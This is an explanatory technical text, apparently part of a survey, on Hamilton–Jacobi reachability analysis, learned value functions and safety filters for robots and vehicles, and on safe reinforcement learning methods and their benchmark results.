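The doomed car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. For a horizon of one second, V is 4 metres, because full braking leaves the car 4 metres from the wall. For 2.5 seconds, V is −5 metres, because the car needs 25 metres to stop, 5 more than it has. V stays at −5 metres for longer horizons, because the car would have stopped by then.

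The states with V(τ, x) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the controller cannot rule out a failure within τ seconds. At 20 m/s, the car's tube extends 16 metres back from the wall for a one-second horizon and 25 metres for horizons of 2.5 seconds or more. If the horizon is too short, the tube therefore leaves out states from which the controller cannot prevent a later failure.

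To compute V, start with no time left, when V(0, x) = h(x). With a little more time Δ, the lowest margin is either the present one or the best value that the controller can secure after one short step:

V(τ + Δ, x) ≈ min{h(x), max_u min_w V(τ, x + f(x, u, w)Δ)}.

As Δ shrinks to zero, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality,

max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − h(x)} = 0, where H(x, p) = max_u min_w p · f(x, u, w).

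Both terms must be at most zero, and at least one must equal zero. If the car is moving away from the wall, its margin is lowest now, so V = h and the second term is zero. If it is approaching the wall, the first term is zero, and V falls as the horizon grows, with slope H. For the braking car, H = −v + 8τ until it stops. This is the negative of the car's speed after τ seconds, so extending the horizon lowers V by the distance the car covers in the added time.

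In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that the tube consists of exactly the states where the solution is not positive. A machine might enter the failure set and leave it before the end of the horizon, so their proof lets the disturbance freeze the motion at any moment.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the theorem also requires the velocities that the disturbance can produce to form a convex set, in every state and for every input. In their counterexample, a particle drifts towards an obstacle that is a single point, while the controller and the disturbance push it sideways. The controller can push with any strength up to 1, but the disturbance can only push at full strength, left or right.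 By switching direction fast enough, the disturbance can bring the particle arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so V is zero and the state counts as lost under the theorem. But the disturbance cannot make the particle hit the obstacle exactly. If the controller does nothing at first, the disturbance has to push the particle off the line towards the obstacle at some moment, and the controller can then keep that gap from closing.

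Such errors affect only states exactly on the border, and a gust that can take any strength up to its limit satisfies the condition. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry.

### Two aircraft on a grid

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on two aircraft in a plane, a problem now called Air3D. One aircraft, the evader, is the controller and tries to avoid a collision. The other, the pursuer, is the disturbance and tries to cause one. Only their relative position (x, y) and relative heading ψ matter, so the state has three numbers instead of six. If both fly at speed v and turn at rates a and b, the pursuer's motion as seen from the evader is

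x′ = −v + v cos ψ + ay, y′ = v sin ψ − ax, ψ′ = b − a.

With turn rates of up to ω in either direction, the function H becomes

H = v(p₁(cos ψ − 1) + p₂ sin ψ) + ω|p₁y − p₂x − p₃| − ω|p₃|.

The absolute values appear because each pilot's best turn is as hard as possible, and the sign of the expression inside each one gives the direction, left or right. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) use speeds of 5 m/s, turn rates of up to 1 radian per second, a collision distance of 5 metres and a horizon of 2 seconds.

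The program covers a box of states with a regular grid and stores h at every point. At each time step, it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points, computes H, and updates V at that rate. The program keeps the old value wherever the new one is higher, since a longer horizon can only lower the margin. The time step has to be short enough that no effect can cross a whole cell in one step. When the program reaches the full horizon, the points with V ≤ 0 mark the tube, and the slope of V at any state gives the best evasive turn.

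Air3D has an exact solution to compare the numerical result with. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, ran similar comparisons on other problems in two and three dimensions. A new machine usually has no exact solution, and the computed boundary may lie on either side of the true one. Mitchell and colleagues note that some methods from viability theory guarantee which side the computed boundary lies on, but locate the true boundary only to the nearest grid cell.

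The choice of program can also affect the computed tube. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with a standard one from Stanford. On Air3D with 51 points per dimension, the two tubes differed by 4 cells out of about 11,200. On a four-dimensional pursuit, Weekly and Bayen's tube was 7 per cent smaller, so more states were classified as safe. The two programs used different assumptions about V beyond the edge of the grid and smoothed it by different amounts. With these settings matched, the difference fell below 1 per cent. A designer who relies on a computed tube therefore needs to add a margin around it and justify the margin's size separately.

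### The curse of dimensionality

A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points in three dimensions, 100 million in four and a trillion in six. At four bytes per value, Air3D needs 4 megabytes and a machine with six state variables needs 4 terabytes. A quadrotor model with 13 state variables would need 10²⁶ points. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concludes that this exponential growth, called the curse of dimensionality, makes direct use of the method intractable in most cases. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively in up to three dimensions, and slowly in four or five.

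Faster hardware has made a large difference within those limits. Weekly and Bayen recompute the whole Air3D tube 112 times a second on one workstation GPU:

| Problem | Points per dimension | Tubes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 51 | 112 |
| Air3D | 101 | 9.8 |
| Four-dimensional pursuit | 31 | 61 |
| Four-dimensional pursuit | 51 | 4.5 |

On a small computer designed for robots, the first of these rates falls to 35.

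Engineers have usually computed a tube once, over minutes or hours, and stored it. A stored tube is reliable only if the assumptions behind it still hold. If rain cuts the car's braking from 8 to 6 m/s², the tube at 20 m/s should grow from 25 to 33 metres. A solver that runs inside the control loop can update the tube at once, provided something measures the grip. Weekly and Bayen have yet to test this in a safety filter. Their closed-loop simulation used the solver to decide which of six quadcopters should fly to which wildfire.

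Their solver handles at most four dimensions, and they state that the exponential growth remains. At the rate it achieves with 101 points per dimension, computing a trillion points would take about 28 hours, if a GPU could hold them. For larger systems, they recommend splitting the problem into smaller ones or learning an approximation. Splitting works only for machines with suitable dynamics.

### Replacing the grid with a network

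Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach in 2021, which replaces the grid with a neural network that takes τ and x and estimates V. To train the network, a computer picks random states and times, calculates how far the network is from satisfying the variational inequality at those points, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training starts with short horizons and gradually extends them. It doesn't require the true solution, and the size of the network doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained such a network for a six-dimensional model of a landing rocket in about two hours.

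The network never satisfies the equation exactly. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the residual, r = ∂V/∂τ − H, whose sign determines whether the error is dangerous. A positive residual pushes the estimate above the true value, so some unsafe states appear safe, while a negative one only makes the filter more cautious. DeepReach penalises both equally. On Air6D, which is Air3D with each aircraft's position and heading given separately, DeepReach's estimate was too high at about half of all states, and it classified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

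*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves a stronger result for machines without disturbances. A function with kinks, where its slope jumps, can satisfy the variational inequality almost everywhere and still be wrong, but it always lies on or above the true value, so all its errors are on the dangerous side. Real networks also have errors away from the kinks, which may explain why Givens and colleagues found errors in both directions.

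### Training a network to err towards caution

A function W is called a subsolution if W ≤ h and ∂W/∂τ − H(x, ∇W) ≤ 0 in every state. A subsolution never exceeds the true value, and it is easier to recognise than the true value itself.

Suppose an engineer guesses W = d − v²/12 for the approaching car, which assumes the brakes give only 6 m/s². The residual is −v/3, so the guess passes, and every state it marks as safe is safe. The guess d − v²/20, which assumes 10 m/s², has a residual of +v/5 and fails. Neither check requires knowing the right answer, d − v²/16.

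ConDR trains a network towards a subsolution. Its output has the form

V_θ(τ, x) = h(x) − τ · softplus(N_θ(τ, x)),

where N_θ is the network and softplus is a function that is always positive. The estimate therefore can't exceed h, whatever the weights are. The other inequality has to come from training. Instead of aiming for r = 0, ConDR aims for r ≤ −ε, with a small margin ε, and the main penalty applies only where r is above −ε.

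That penalty alone has a useless solution, in which every state is unsafe. When Givens and colleagues trained a network this way, it classified every safe state as unsafe. With this network as the filter, collisions occurred in 35 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent without a filter, presumably because it always overrode the pilot and its slopes gave no information about where to turn. ConDR therefore adds a second penalty, which is small only where r is close to −ε or V_θ is close to h. A third, weaker penalty discourages residuals far below −ε.

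Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution V_ε of the shifted problem satisfies

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V.

Its tube therefore contains the true tube, and its value is too low by at most ετ. In most of their tests ε was 0.02 and the horizon was 1, so the error would be at most 0.02, compared with a collision distance of 0.25. The theorem covers the exact solution but not the trained network, which only approximates it.

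The margin also gives some protection against a wrong model. If r stays below −ε and the true H differs from the modelled one by at most ε, the tube still contains every unsafe state. In simulation, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same percentage without updating the filter's model. The collision rate held steady until the percentage roughly matched ε.

### Collision rates with and without a filter

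The tests covered Air3D, Air6D, a nine-state system of three cooperating vehicles, and a 13-state quadrotor that had to avoid a cylinder. The original controllers kept the vehicles going straight. The filter left their inputs unchanged until V_θ fell to zero, then replaced them with the best evasive input.

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, pursuer steers at the evader | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
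| Air3D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, safe starts, pursuer steers at the evader | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Air6D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Air3D, unchecked starts | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Air6D, unchecked starts | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles, unchecked starts | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, unchecked starts | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

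ConDR had the fewest collisions in every test. It also beat MADR, a successor to DeepReach that adds simulated runs to the training. ConDR intervened about as often as DeepReach except on the quadrotor, where it intervened in 1.4 per cent of steps and DeepReach in 0.6 per cent. Givens and colleagues also tried enlarging DeepReach's tube after training. This eliminated the collisions on Air3D too, but the filter then intervened 60 to 80 per cent more often than ConDR's.

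The rows with safe starts are the most informative because a grid solution had confirmed that the evader could escape from those states, so every collision there is a failure of the filter. With unchecked starts, a collision may have been unavoidable from the beginning in some of the runs.

On Air6D with the learned pursuer, ConDR's filter failed in 7.8 per cent of runs, although the network had classified only 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. A filter needs an accurate slope of V_θ as well as the right sign, because the slope determines its evasive turn. It also has no time to spare if it starts turning only when V_θ reaches zero. The learned pursuer came from a DeepReach network and was not a true worst case, so a better pursuer might have caught more evaders.

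### What 200,000 samples can show

A designer could still prove a guarantee for a trained network. If r ≤ δ at every state and time up to the horizon T, and V_θ never exceeds h, the set of states with V_θ ≤ δT contains the entire true tube. The designer would only have to find δ and enlarge the network's tube to that set.

Givens and colleagues estimate δ by sampling. They draw 200,000 random states and times, calculate the violation at each, sort the results and take the one at rank 198,137 as δ. A simple 99th percentile would be at rank 198,000. The extra 137 ranks, about three standard deviations, allow for sampling error. They then have 99.9 per cent confidence that the violation is at most δ on 99 per cent of the sampled region. This conformal bound needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

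The proof, however, requires the inequality to hold everywhere, and the bound does not limit the size of the violation on the remaining 1 per cent. Most of the sampled region is far from danger. In Air3D the unsafe set fills only 8.6 per cent of the box, so 1 per cent of the box is as large as 12 per cent of the unsafe set. The exceptions could all lie along the boundary, where a filter acts. More samples would reduce the share of exceptions but never eliminate it. Givens and colleagues therefore present the enlarged tube as an estimate, not a formal certificate.

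Another kind of conformal bound comes from testing complete runs. The designer simulates the learned controller from many random starts, compares each result with the network's prediction, and raises the threshold for calling a state safe until failures are rare enough. The bound applies directly to the share of starts that end in a collision, but only for starts drawn in the same way and for the disturbances in the simulation. A machine with a 1 per cent risk of collision per encounter would still have a 50 per cent chance of at least one collision in 69 independent encounters.

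### Longer horizons and more dimensions

DeepReach and ConDR both calculate the network's slopes, which are hard to learn when V has sharp edges or the horizon is long. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids slopes by returning to the step-by-step formula for V. For many machines, as with the turning aircraft, the best input is always at one of its limits. The method therefore tries the upper and lower limit of each input, evaluates the network at the two resulting states, and selects the limit that gives the better value. It does the same for the disturbance. It also divides the horizon into windows and trains a network for each, starting with the last window and freezing each network before training the one for the preceding window.

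In one test, two cars approached each other at a bottleneck beside a stranded vehicle, and one had to give way early. Over an eight-second horizon, the learned controllers failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, while a DeepReach successor and a reinforcement-learning method failed in at least 96 per cent.

In another test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate. Feng and colleagues' network classified 3.7 per cent of all states as safe, and nearly all of these passed a sampled check that allowed a 1 per cent failure rate. The share is small mainly because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states. The two competing methods had no states that passed.

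The largest benchmark had 80 state variables. The network wrongly predicted success for 2.1 per cent of the states from which the system fails, about the same rate as the DeepReach successor. This problem is easier than one would expect with 80 variables, because it breaks down into small parts. That is also why its exact solution is known.

Feng and colleagues then trained a filter for simulated racing cars, with an overhead image of more than 16,000 pixels as its main input. In 50 runs on unfamiliar tracks, the car with the filter never crashed, while the car without it crashed in 48 per cent of runs. Fifty runs without a crash imply, at 95 per cent confidence, a crash rate below about 6 per cent. A small real car with the filter also completed ten laps at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision.

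### When the obstacles move

Apart from the racing filter, these methods compute V for one arrangement of obstacles at a time, but in a warehouse the arrangement can keep changing. Combining the value functions of single obstacles is an unsafe shortcut, for the same reason that the guarantees for the wall and the lorry could not be combined. When Jang and Xiao tested it with exact values for each obstacle, the robot still crashed in 1.3 per cent of runs among dead ends.

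Their own method caps h at a small distance c. This leaves the safe set unchanged, and an obstacle further away than vT + c then cannot affect V within the horizon T. The network therefore takes as input only the obstacles within that distance, up to six discs. If there are more, the program merges neighbouring discs into larger ones that cover them, which can only make the robot more cautious. Training maximises the volume that the network marks as safe, penalises violations of the subsolution inequality, and searches for the obstacle arrangements where those violations are worst.

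Jang and Xiao tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables in nine kinds of scene. The car had no collisions and, within the accuracy of the grid, the method marked no unsafe state as safe. It still recovered between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the true safe set. Each of the six competing methods failed in at least one kind of scene. Preparing a new scene took at most 10 milliseconds, compared with 53 to 248 for recomputing the grid. The method failed only in crowded scenes with more than six obstacles in a window.

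For a quadrotor with ten state variables, no grid solution exists, so only simulated runs could show errors. Between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The trade-off was caution among dense obstacles, where the filter recovered only 79 per cent of the states known to be safe. With a DeepReach network trained separately for each scene, 0.1 to 13 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Jang and Xiao do not claim that their method is formally sound, because training enforces the inequality only approximately.

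### Barrier functions from the value function

When a filter takes over only at V = 0, the resulting motion is jittery and often unsuitable for real machines, according to Borquez and colleagues. A control barrier-value function responds gradually, like an ordinary barrier function, and respects the actuators' limits. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, give the definition for a machine without disturbances:

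V_γ(τ, x) = max_u min_(0≤s≤τ) e^(γs) h(x(s)).

The exponential factor gives later margins more weight, so a low but positive margin in the distant future matters less. The variational inequality gains one term:

max{∂V_γ/∂τ − H(x, ∇V_γ) − γV_γ, V_γ − h(x)} = 0.

Because the first part is never positive, there is always an admissible input that keeps V_γ from decreasing faster than the rate γV_γ. This is the barrier condition, and it already accounts for the actuators' limits.

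The exponential factor is positive, so it can't change the sign of the margin. For a long enough horizon, the doomed car therefore has a negative V_γ for every γ. The linear chain of barrier conditions with a gain of 1 certified the same car as safe.

The choice of γ affects only how the car approaches the wall. At 20 m/s with γ = 0.2, the filter starts to act 100 metres away, with a deceleration of about 4 m/s² that eases as the car slows. With γ = 1, it starts to act at 28 metres and must brake at the full 8 m/s². At that point, the time at which the weighted margin is lowest jumps from the present to about two seconds ahead. This puts a kink in V_γ, which is a problem for the quadratic program because it uses the slope of V_γ.

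Kim and colleagues' reachability barrier networks approximate V_γ with a smooth network and take γ as an extra input so that an operator can adjust it while the machine runs. In simulations with three vehicles and nine state variables, 0.8 to 2.2 per cent of all starts ended in a collision although the network had classified them as safe. The figure was about 30 per cent for barrier functions learned by an older method. A conformal correction reduced the networks' figure to zero in these tests, but the corrected networks wrongly classified 7 to 16 per cent of starts as unsafe.

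They also ran three wheeled robots in a small arena for five minutes at each setting. Without a filter, the robots collided about seven times a minute. With the network, they collided once in five minutes at γ = 0, twice at γ = 0.5 and nine times at γ = 1. Five of those nine happened outside the region of states covered in training. Robots could leave that region during a deadlock, when two that blocked each other drifted out together.

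## Experiments with learning agents

The networks in the previous section mostly learned from equations of motion that their designers supplied. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such equations. It observes the state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that maps states to actions) to collect more reward. To teach it about safety, designers usually add a second signal, the cost, which is positive whenever a step violates a constraint.

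### A cap on expected cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives its usual form:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ χ.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, χ is the cap, and E is the average over starting states and chance events. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends such a cap for quantities like total energy consumption, where only the sum matters.

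The cap applies to an average over runs, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on collisions in any single run. If every violating step adds 1 to the total and χ is 25, an agent may break the rule 25 times in every run, or 250 times in one run out of ten and never in the others. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that some starting states may also stay unsafe, as long as safer ones offset them in the average.

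The discount weakens the cap further. Suppose a crash counts as 1 and ends the run, the cap χ is 0.01, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, with ten steps a second. A crash after one minute adds only 0.0024 to the sum, so a car that crashes in every run, but never in the first 46 seconds, satisfies the cap.

Setting χ to zero closes these loopholes in theory, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But the agent has to estimate the average from a limited number of runs, which cannot rule out rare crashes.

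### A penalty at the wall

Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent fails. For a machine with inertia, the penalty arrives long after the mistake. A car approaching the wall at 20 m/s has to start braking 25 metres away, but the agent is penalized only when the car hits the wall. The agent has to crash to learn from the penalty, and then has to work out that its mistake was many steps earlier.

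Once learning is complete, a penalty can work. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that if every unrecoverable state leads to failure within some time T, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, without making it any worse at its task. The size they prove sufficient depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If a reward t seconds away counts for e^(−t/τ) of its value, no reward rate exceeds R, and the worst recoverable state is worth nothing, any penalty above

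Rτ(e^(T/τ) − 1)

is enough. Suppose the car earns one point per metre, cannot reverse and never exceeds 20 m/s. T is then 2.5 seconds, the longest that a doomed car can put off the collision. For an agent with a τ of 10 seconds, a crash has to cost as much as 57 metres of driving. With a τ of a quarter of a second, the formula gives 110 kilometres.

The theorem applies to an agent that has found the best policy, so it doesn't limit the number of crashes while the agent is learning. Massiani and colleagues also warn that a very large penalty can hinder exploration.

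They also show that penalties work poorly when some risk is permitted. To make an agent accept a small risk, the penalty has to make the safe and unsafe actions equally attractive. In their example, an agent that always fails then scores exactly the same as one that never fails, so training may produce either.

### A one-step safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, aimed for no violations at all during learning. They put a correction step, which they call a safety layer, between the policy and the machine. It uses a simple model of how the action a changes a safety signal c over one time step:

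c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

A small neural network learns g from recorded data. The layer then picks the action closest to the policy's choice μ(s) for which the predicted signal stays at or below its limit C. If only one constraint matters at a time, the answer is

a = μ(s) − λg(s), with λ = max{0, (g(s)ᵀμ(s) + c(s) − C)/(g(s)ᵀg(s))}.

For the car, c is minus the distance to the wall and C is zero. The car keeps moving when the action is zero, but the formula has no term for this motion, so one must be added. With this term and steps of 0.1 seconds, the car's next distance is d − 0.1v − 0.005u. At a constant 20 m/s, the layer first intervenes about 2 metres from the wall, which is far too late to stop. A filter that checks only the constraint set intervenes just as late.

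Dalal and colleagues knew about this problem and dealt with it by moving the limit inwards. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent set a ball's velocity directly, inside a line or cube of side 1, and the layer started correcting 0.1 from the edge. In the other two, the agent steered a spaceship with its thrusters, so inertia mattered, and the margin was 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. Across ten training runs on each task, the agent with the layer never violated a constraint.

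They also tried penalizing the agent near the boundary, at six different distances, and a significant share of runs ended in a violation at every distance. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the safety layer, because without it most runs ended at a wall before the agent found any reward.

A fixed margin works for a slow machine with strong actuators. With a margin of 2 metres, the example car could stop from at most 5.7 m/s. At 20 m/s it needs a margin of 25 metres, and the safety layer would then keep it 25 metres from the wall even at walking pace. Dalal and colleagues limit their claim to physical systems whose actions have fairly short-term consequences, and the spaceship results support it only for the speeds and thrust they simulated.

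The record of zero violations also excludes any that occurred while collecting the data to train g. That data came from 1,000 runs of random actions per task, each ending when it reached the time limit or violated a constraint. The paper suggests that in a real plant, a conservative backup controller would step in at that point.

### The discounted safety equation

A margin that grows correctly with speed requires the recoverable set itself. The value function V from the previous section describes this set, and without disturbances it satisfies

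V(x) = min{h(x), max_u V(x′)},

where h is the present margin and x′ is the next state. Reinforcement learning improves a guess by repeatedly inserting it into the right-hand side. That fails here because the equation has many solutions. If the margin never falls below −100 metres, for example, V = −100 everywhere is one of them, and an agent that starts from this guess never leaves it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount:

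V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ min{h(x), max_u V(x′)}.

Each round of updates now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution. As γ approaches 1, this solution approaches the true value function. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against exact and numerical solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than a grid can handle.

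For any γ below 1, however, the solution errs on the dangerous side. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the present step. V is then an average over early and late endings, and the early ones come before the crash. The border for the car at 20 m/s, with ten steps a second, shows the effect:

| Discount factor γ | Distance from which the car counts as safe |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.7 m |
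| 0.99 | 22.9 m |
| 0.999 | 24.8 m |
| 1 | 25.0 m |

With γ = 0.9, the doomed car 20 metres from the wall has a value of about +8 metres. Designers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, which slows convergence just as the border is becoming accurate. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this way of inserting the discount as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update that also converges but does not move the border.

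*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the shift by instead learning the value of arriving safely at a known base set. The agent receives one point, discounted by the time taken, when it first arrives without having violated a constraint, and nothing otherwise. If the base set is a car at rest short of the wall, braking from 20 m/s at exactly 25 metres takes 25 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, this state is worth 0.78, while the state of the car that cannot stop in time is worth exactly zero. The discount changes the size of the value but not whether it is positive. A learned network still has to distinguish small positive values from zero.

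Other researchers have extended the discounted equation to new tasks. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers machines that must reach a target as well as avoid failure, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the equation to emergency manoeuvres.

### Humanoids and drones

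The one-step update has a second weakness on a machine as complex as a humanoid. Each update carries information about a fall back by only one step, so it takes many updates to reach the stumble that caused the fall. Each update also carries back errors in the current estimate.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) look further ahead. For each recorded state, they draw a random number of steps n, 100 on average, and take the robot's worst actual margin over those steps. They include the network's estimate for the final state only with probability δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1. This makes the updates converge without discounting the margins.

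They tested the method on the Unitree G1 humanoid, first in simulation and then on a real robot, which they pushed or threw balls at. The table gives the share of states that the network classified as safe although the run later ended in a violation:

| Test | One-step update | Multi-step update |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60% | 6.1% |
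| Real robot, pushes | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72% | 31% |

A one-step version without discounted margins did almost as badly in simulation, so the discount was not the main cause of the one-step method's errors. The slow spread of warnings is a more likely cause. On the real robot, a network trained on the outcomes of complete simulated runs still missed 20 per cent of the doomed states in the push test and 23 per cent in the ball test, so most of the multi-step method's remaining errors on the robot probably come from the difference between the simulator and the robot.

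Chen and colleagues' values also apply only to one fixed walking controller. A better controller may be able to recover from states that this one cannot, so the method can raise an alarm but does not provide the recovery action.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) trains one network to choose the safest walking command, which the filter needs, and another to judge how safe that command is. Both work directly from camera images and laser scans. The filter with both sensors had fewer collisions than versions with only one. The project also ran the filters on a real G1 robot after further training on data from physical demonstrations. It reports lower collision rates but does not guarantee safety.

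With an opponent such as wind, the agent has to learn the worst disturbance and the best response at the same time. Feng and colleagues explain that this is unstable because the controller, the disturbance and the value function all change together, so each learns from moving targets. ISAACS, which trains the controller and the disturbance against each other, was one of the two methods that certified no states in their quadrotor test.

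### Reachability in place of cost

Once an agent has an estimate of V, it can replace the cap on average cost with the requirement that V stay nonnegative in every state it visits. The constraint then applies to each run and takes effect at the border of the recoverable set instead of at the wall.

The same idea works for rules that allow limited violations. Suppose a car may spend three seconds per trip above 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, it needs 1.25 seconds of full braking to get down to the limit. If it has only one second left, it has not yet exceeded its allowance but can no longer avoid doing so. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore adds the remaining allowance to the state and works out in advance which actions leave enough of it. The agent then chooses only from those actions.

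### Shields

A learned V can be wrong. A shield (the usual name for a safety filter around a learning agent) instead relies on a safe set that the designer derived from a model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides shields into three types by what they do with an unsafe action.

At ten steps a second, the car at 26 metres and 20 m/s would enter an unrecoverable state on the next step if the agent held its speed. To stay recoverable, the car has to brake at 4.0 m/s² or harder.

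- *Replacement* substitutes a known safe action, such as full braking, or a random choice from the safe range.
- *Projection* applies the closest safe action, braking at 4.0 m/s².
- *Masking* offers the agent only the safe range from the start, so it never proposes anything else.

Projection changes the agent's command least, but it leaves the car exactly on the border, where full braking is the only safe action at every later step. Krasowski and colleagues observed the same effect in their tests. They also found that small numerical errors near the border could leave the projection without a solution.

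They compared the three types on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and random disturbances. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times on each task. No shielded agent ever violated a constraint, while the unshielded agents did so during training, even after their performance had levelled off. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less than projection. Adding a small penalty each time the shield intervened improved the results further. Shielded agents generally learned at least as fast as unshielded ones.

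This comparison is now of historical interest. The zero violations confirm that the mathematics and the code were right, but they don't test the model, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the shields assumed. The method that computed the safe set could handle larger systems, but converting their safe sets into a form the shields could use was too slow.

### Learning to keep a barrier filter feasible

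A barrier function filter is a projection, and its quadratic program can also have no solution when the actuators are too weak. In *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras use learning to prevent this. They distinguish regular obstacles, such as a disc, from irregular ones, such as a rectangle in the path of a robot that cannot slide sideways. Where the machine starts affects feasibility only for irregular obstacles.

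For regular obstacles, the gains in the chain of barrier conditions are learned, with the aim of having the filter intervene as late as possible. This leaves the most freedom if another obstacle appears. The result depends on the training situations, so gains learned only on approaches from far away could still fail when a pedestrian steps out.

For irregular obstacles, Xiao and colleagues sample states near the obstacle and simulate the filter for several steps to see whether its optimization program still has a solution at each step. They train a classifier to separate the states that pass from those that fail, and the filter uses the learned border as an additional barrier constraint. For the car, the ideal constraint would be d ≥ v²/16. They show that if the first program has a solution and the controller respects the added constraint, all later programs have solutions too. This result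 holds only if the classifier is accurate, so they retrain it repeatedly to improve it. The shapes of the obstacles must also be known, although the machine may discover their positions as it moves.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Most published comparisons still use the expected-cost cap. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, robots must reach goals, push objects or circle while avoiding hazards, or run without exceeding a speed limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several algorithms on these tasks and on a related set, Bullet Safety Gymnasium. On the Bullet tasks, with a cost cap of 25, most of the algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because their costs kept oscillating around the cap during training. The paper's own method did better but earned slightly less reward.

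*SB-TRPO* (2025) applies a stricter standard to Safety Gymnasium, scoring methods by their probability of staying safe. A method qualifies for the best reward on a task only if that probability is at least 50 per cent, a threshold far too low for a real vehicle.

Results at the end of training also don't show how many violations occurred during it. *CRAX* (2026) adds up the violations over 500 million training steps on eight tasks. On five of the tasks, P3O, an algorithm based on penalties, learned faster than two methods that adjust their penalty during training, but it had the most violations on seven of the eight. On a task where a humanoid had to respect a speed limit, P3O's average cost during training was more than twice the permitted budget.

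Two navigation tasks were the only ones in which every method noticeably exceeded the budget. According to *CRAX*, this happened because the agents had to find out which behaviour was unsafe before they could avoid it.

### Exploring without crossing the border

An agent without a model cannot avoid this problem by exploring more carefully. Suppose it is driving towards the wall at 20 m/s and has never used its brakes. It has to start braking 25 metres from the wall if the brakes can deliver 8 m/s², but 100 metres away if they can deliver only 2 m/s². Until it brakes, its observations are the same in both cases. If it first brakes at 50 metres, it stops well short of the wall with the strong brakes but hits it at 14 m/s with the weak ones.

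The agent can safely learn to brake later if it knows two things about this car in advance. The first is that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², which lets the agent test them safely from 100 metres. The second is that the brakes work equally well everywhere on the road, so a measurement of 8 m/s² far from the wall also holds close to it. The agent can then start braking 25 metres from the wall instead of 100. It cannot rely on the second assumption if there may be a patch of ice in the last 30 metres, because no test further back would reveal the ice.

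Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) gave the agent a probabilistic belief about how its surroundings may behave. The agent may explore only in ways that leave it able to return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. Finding the best such policy is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's belief.

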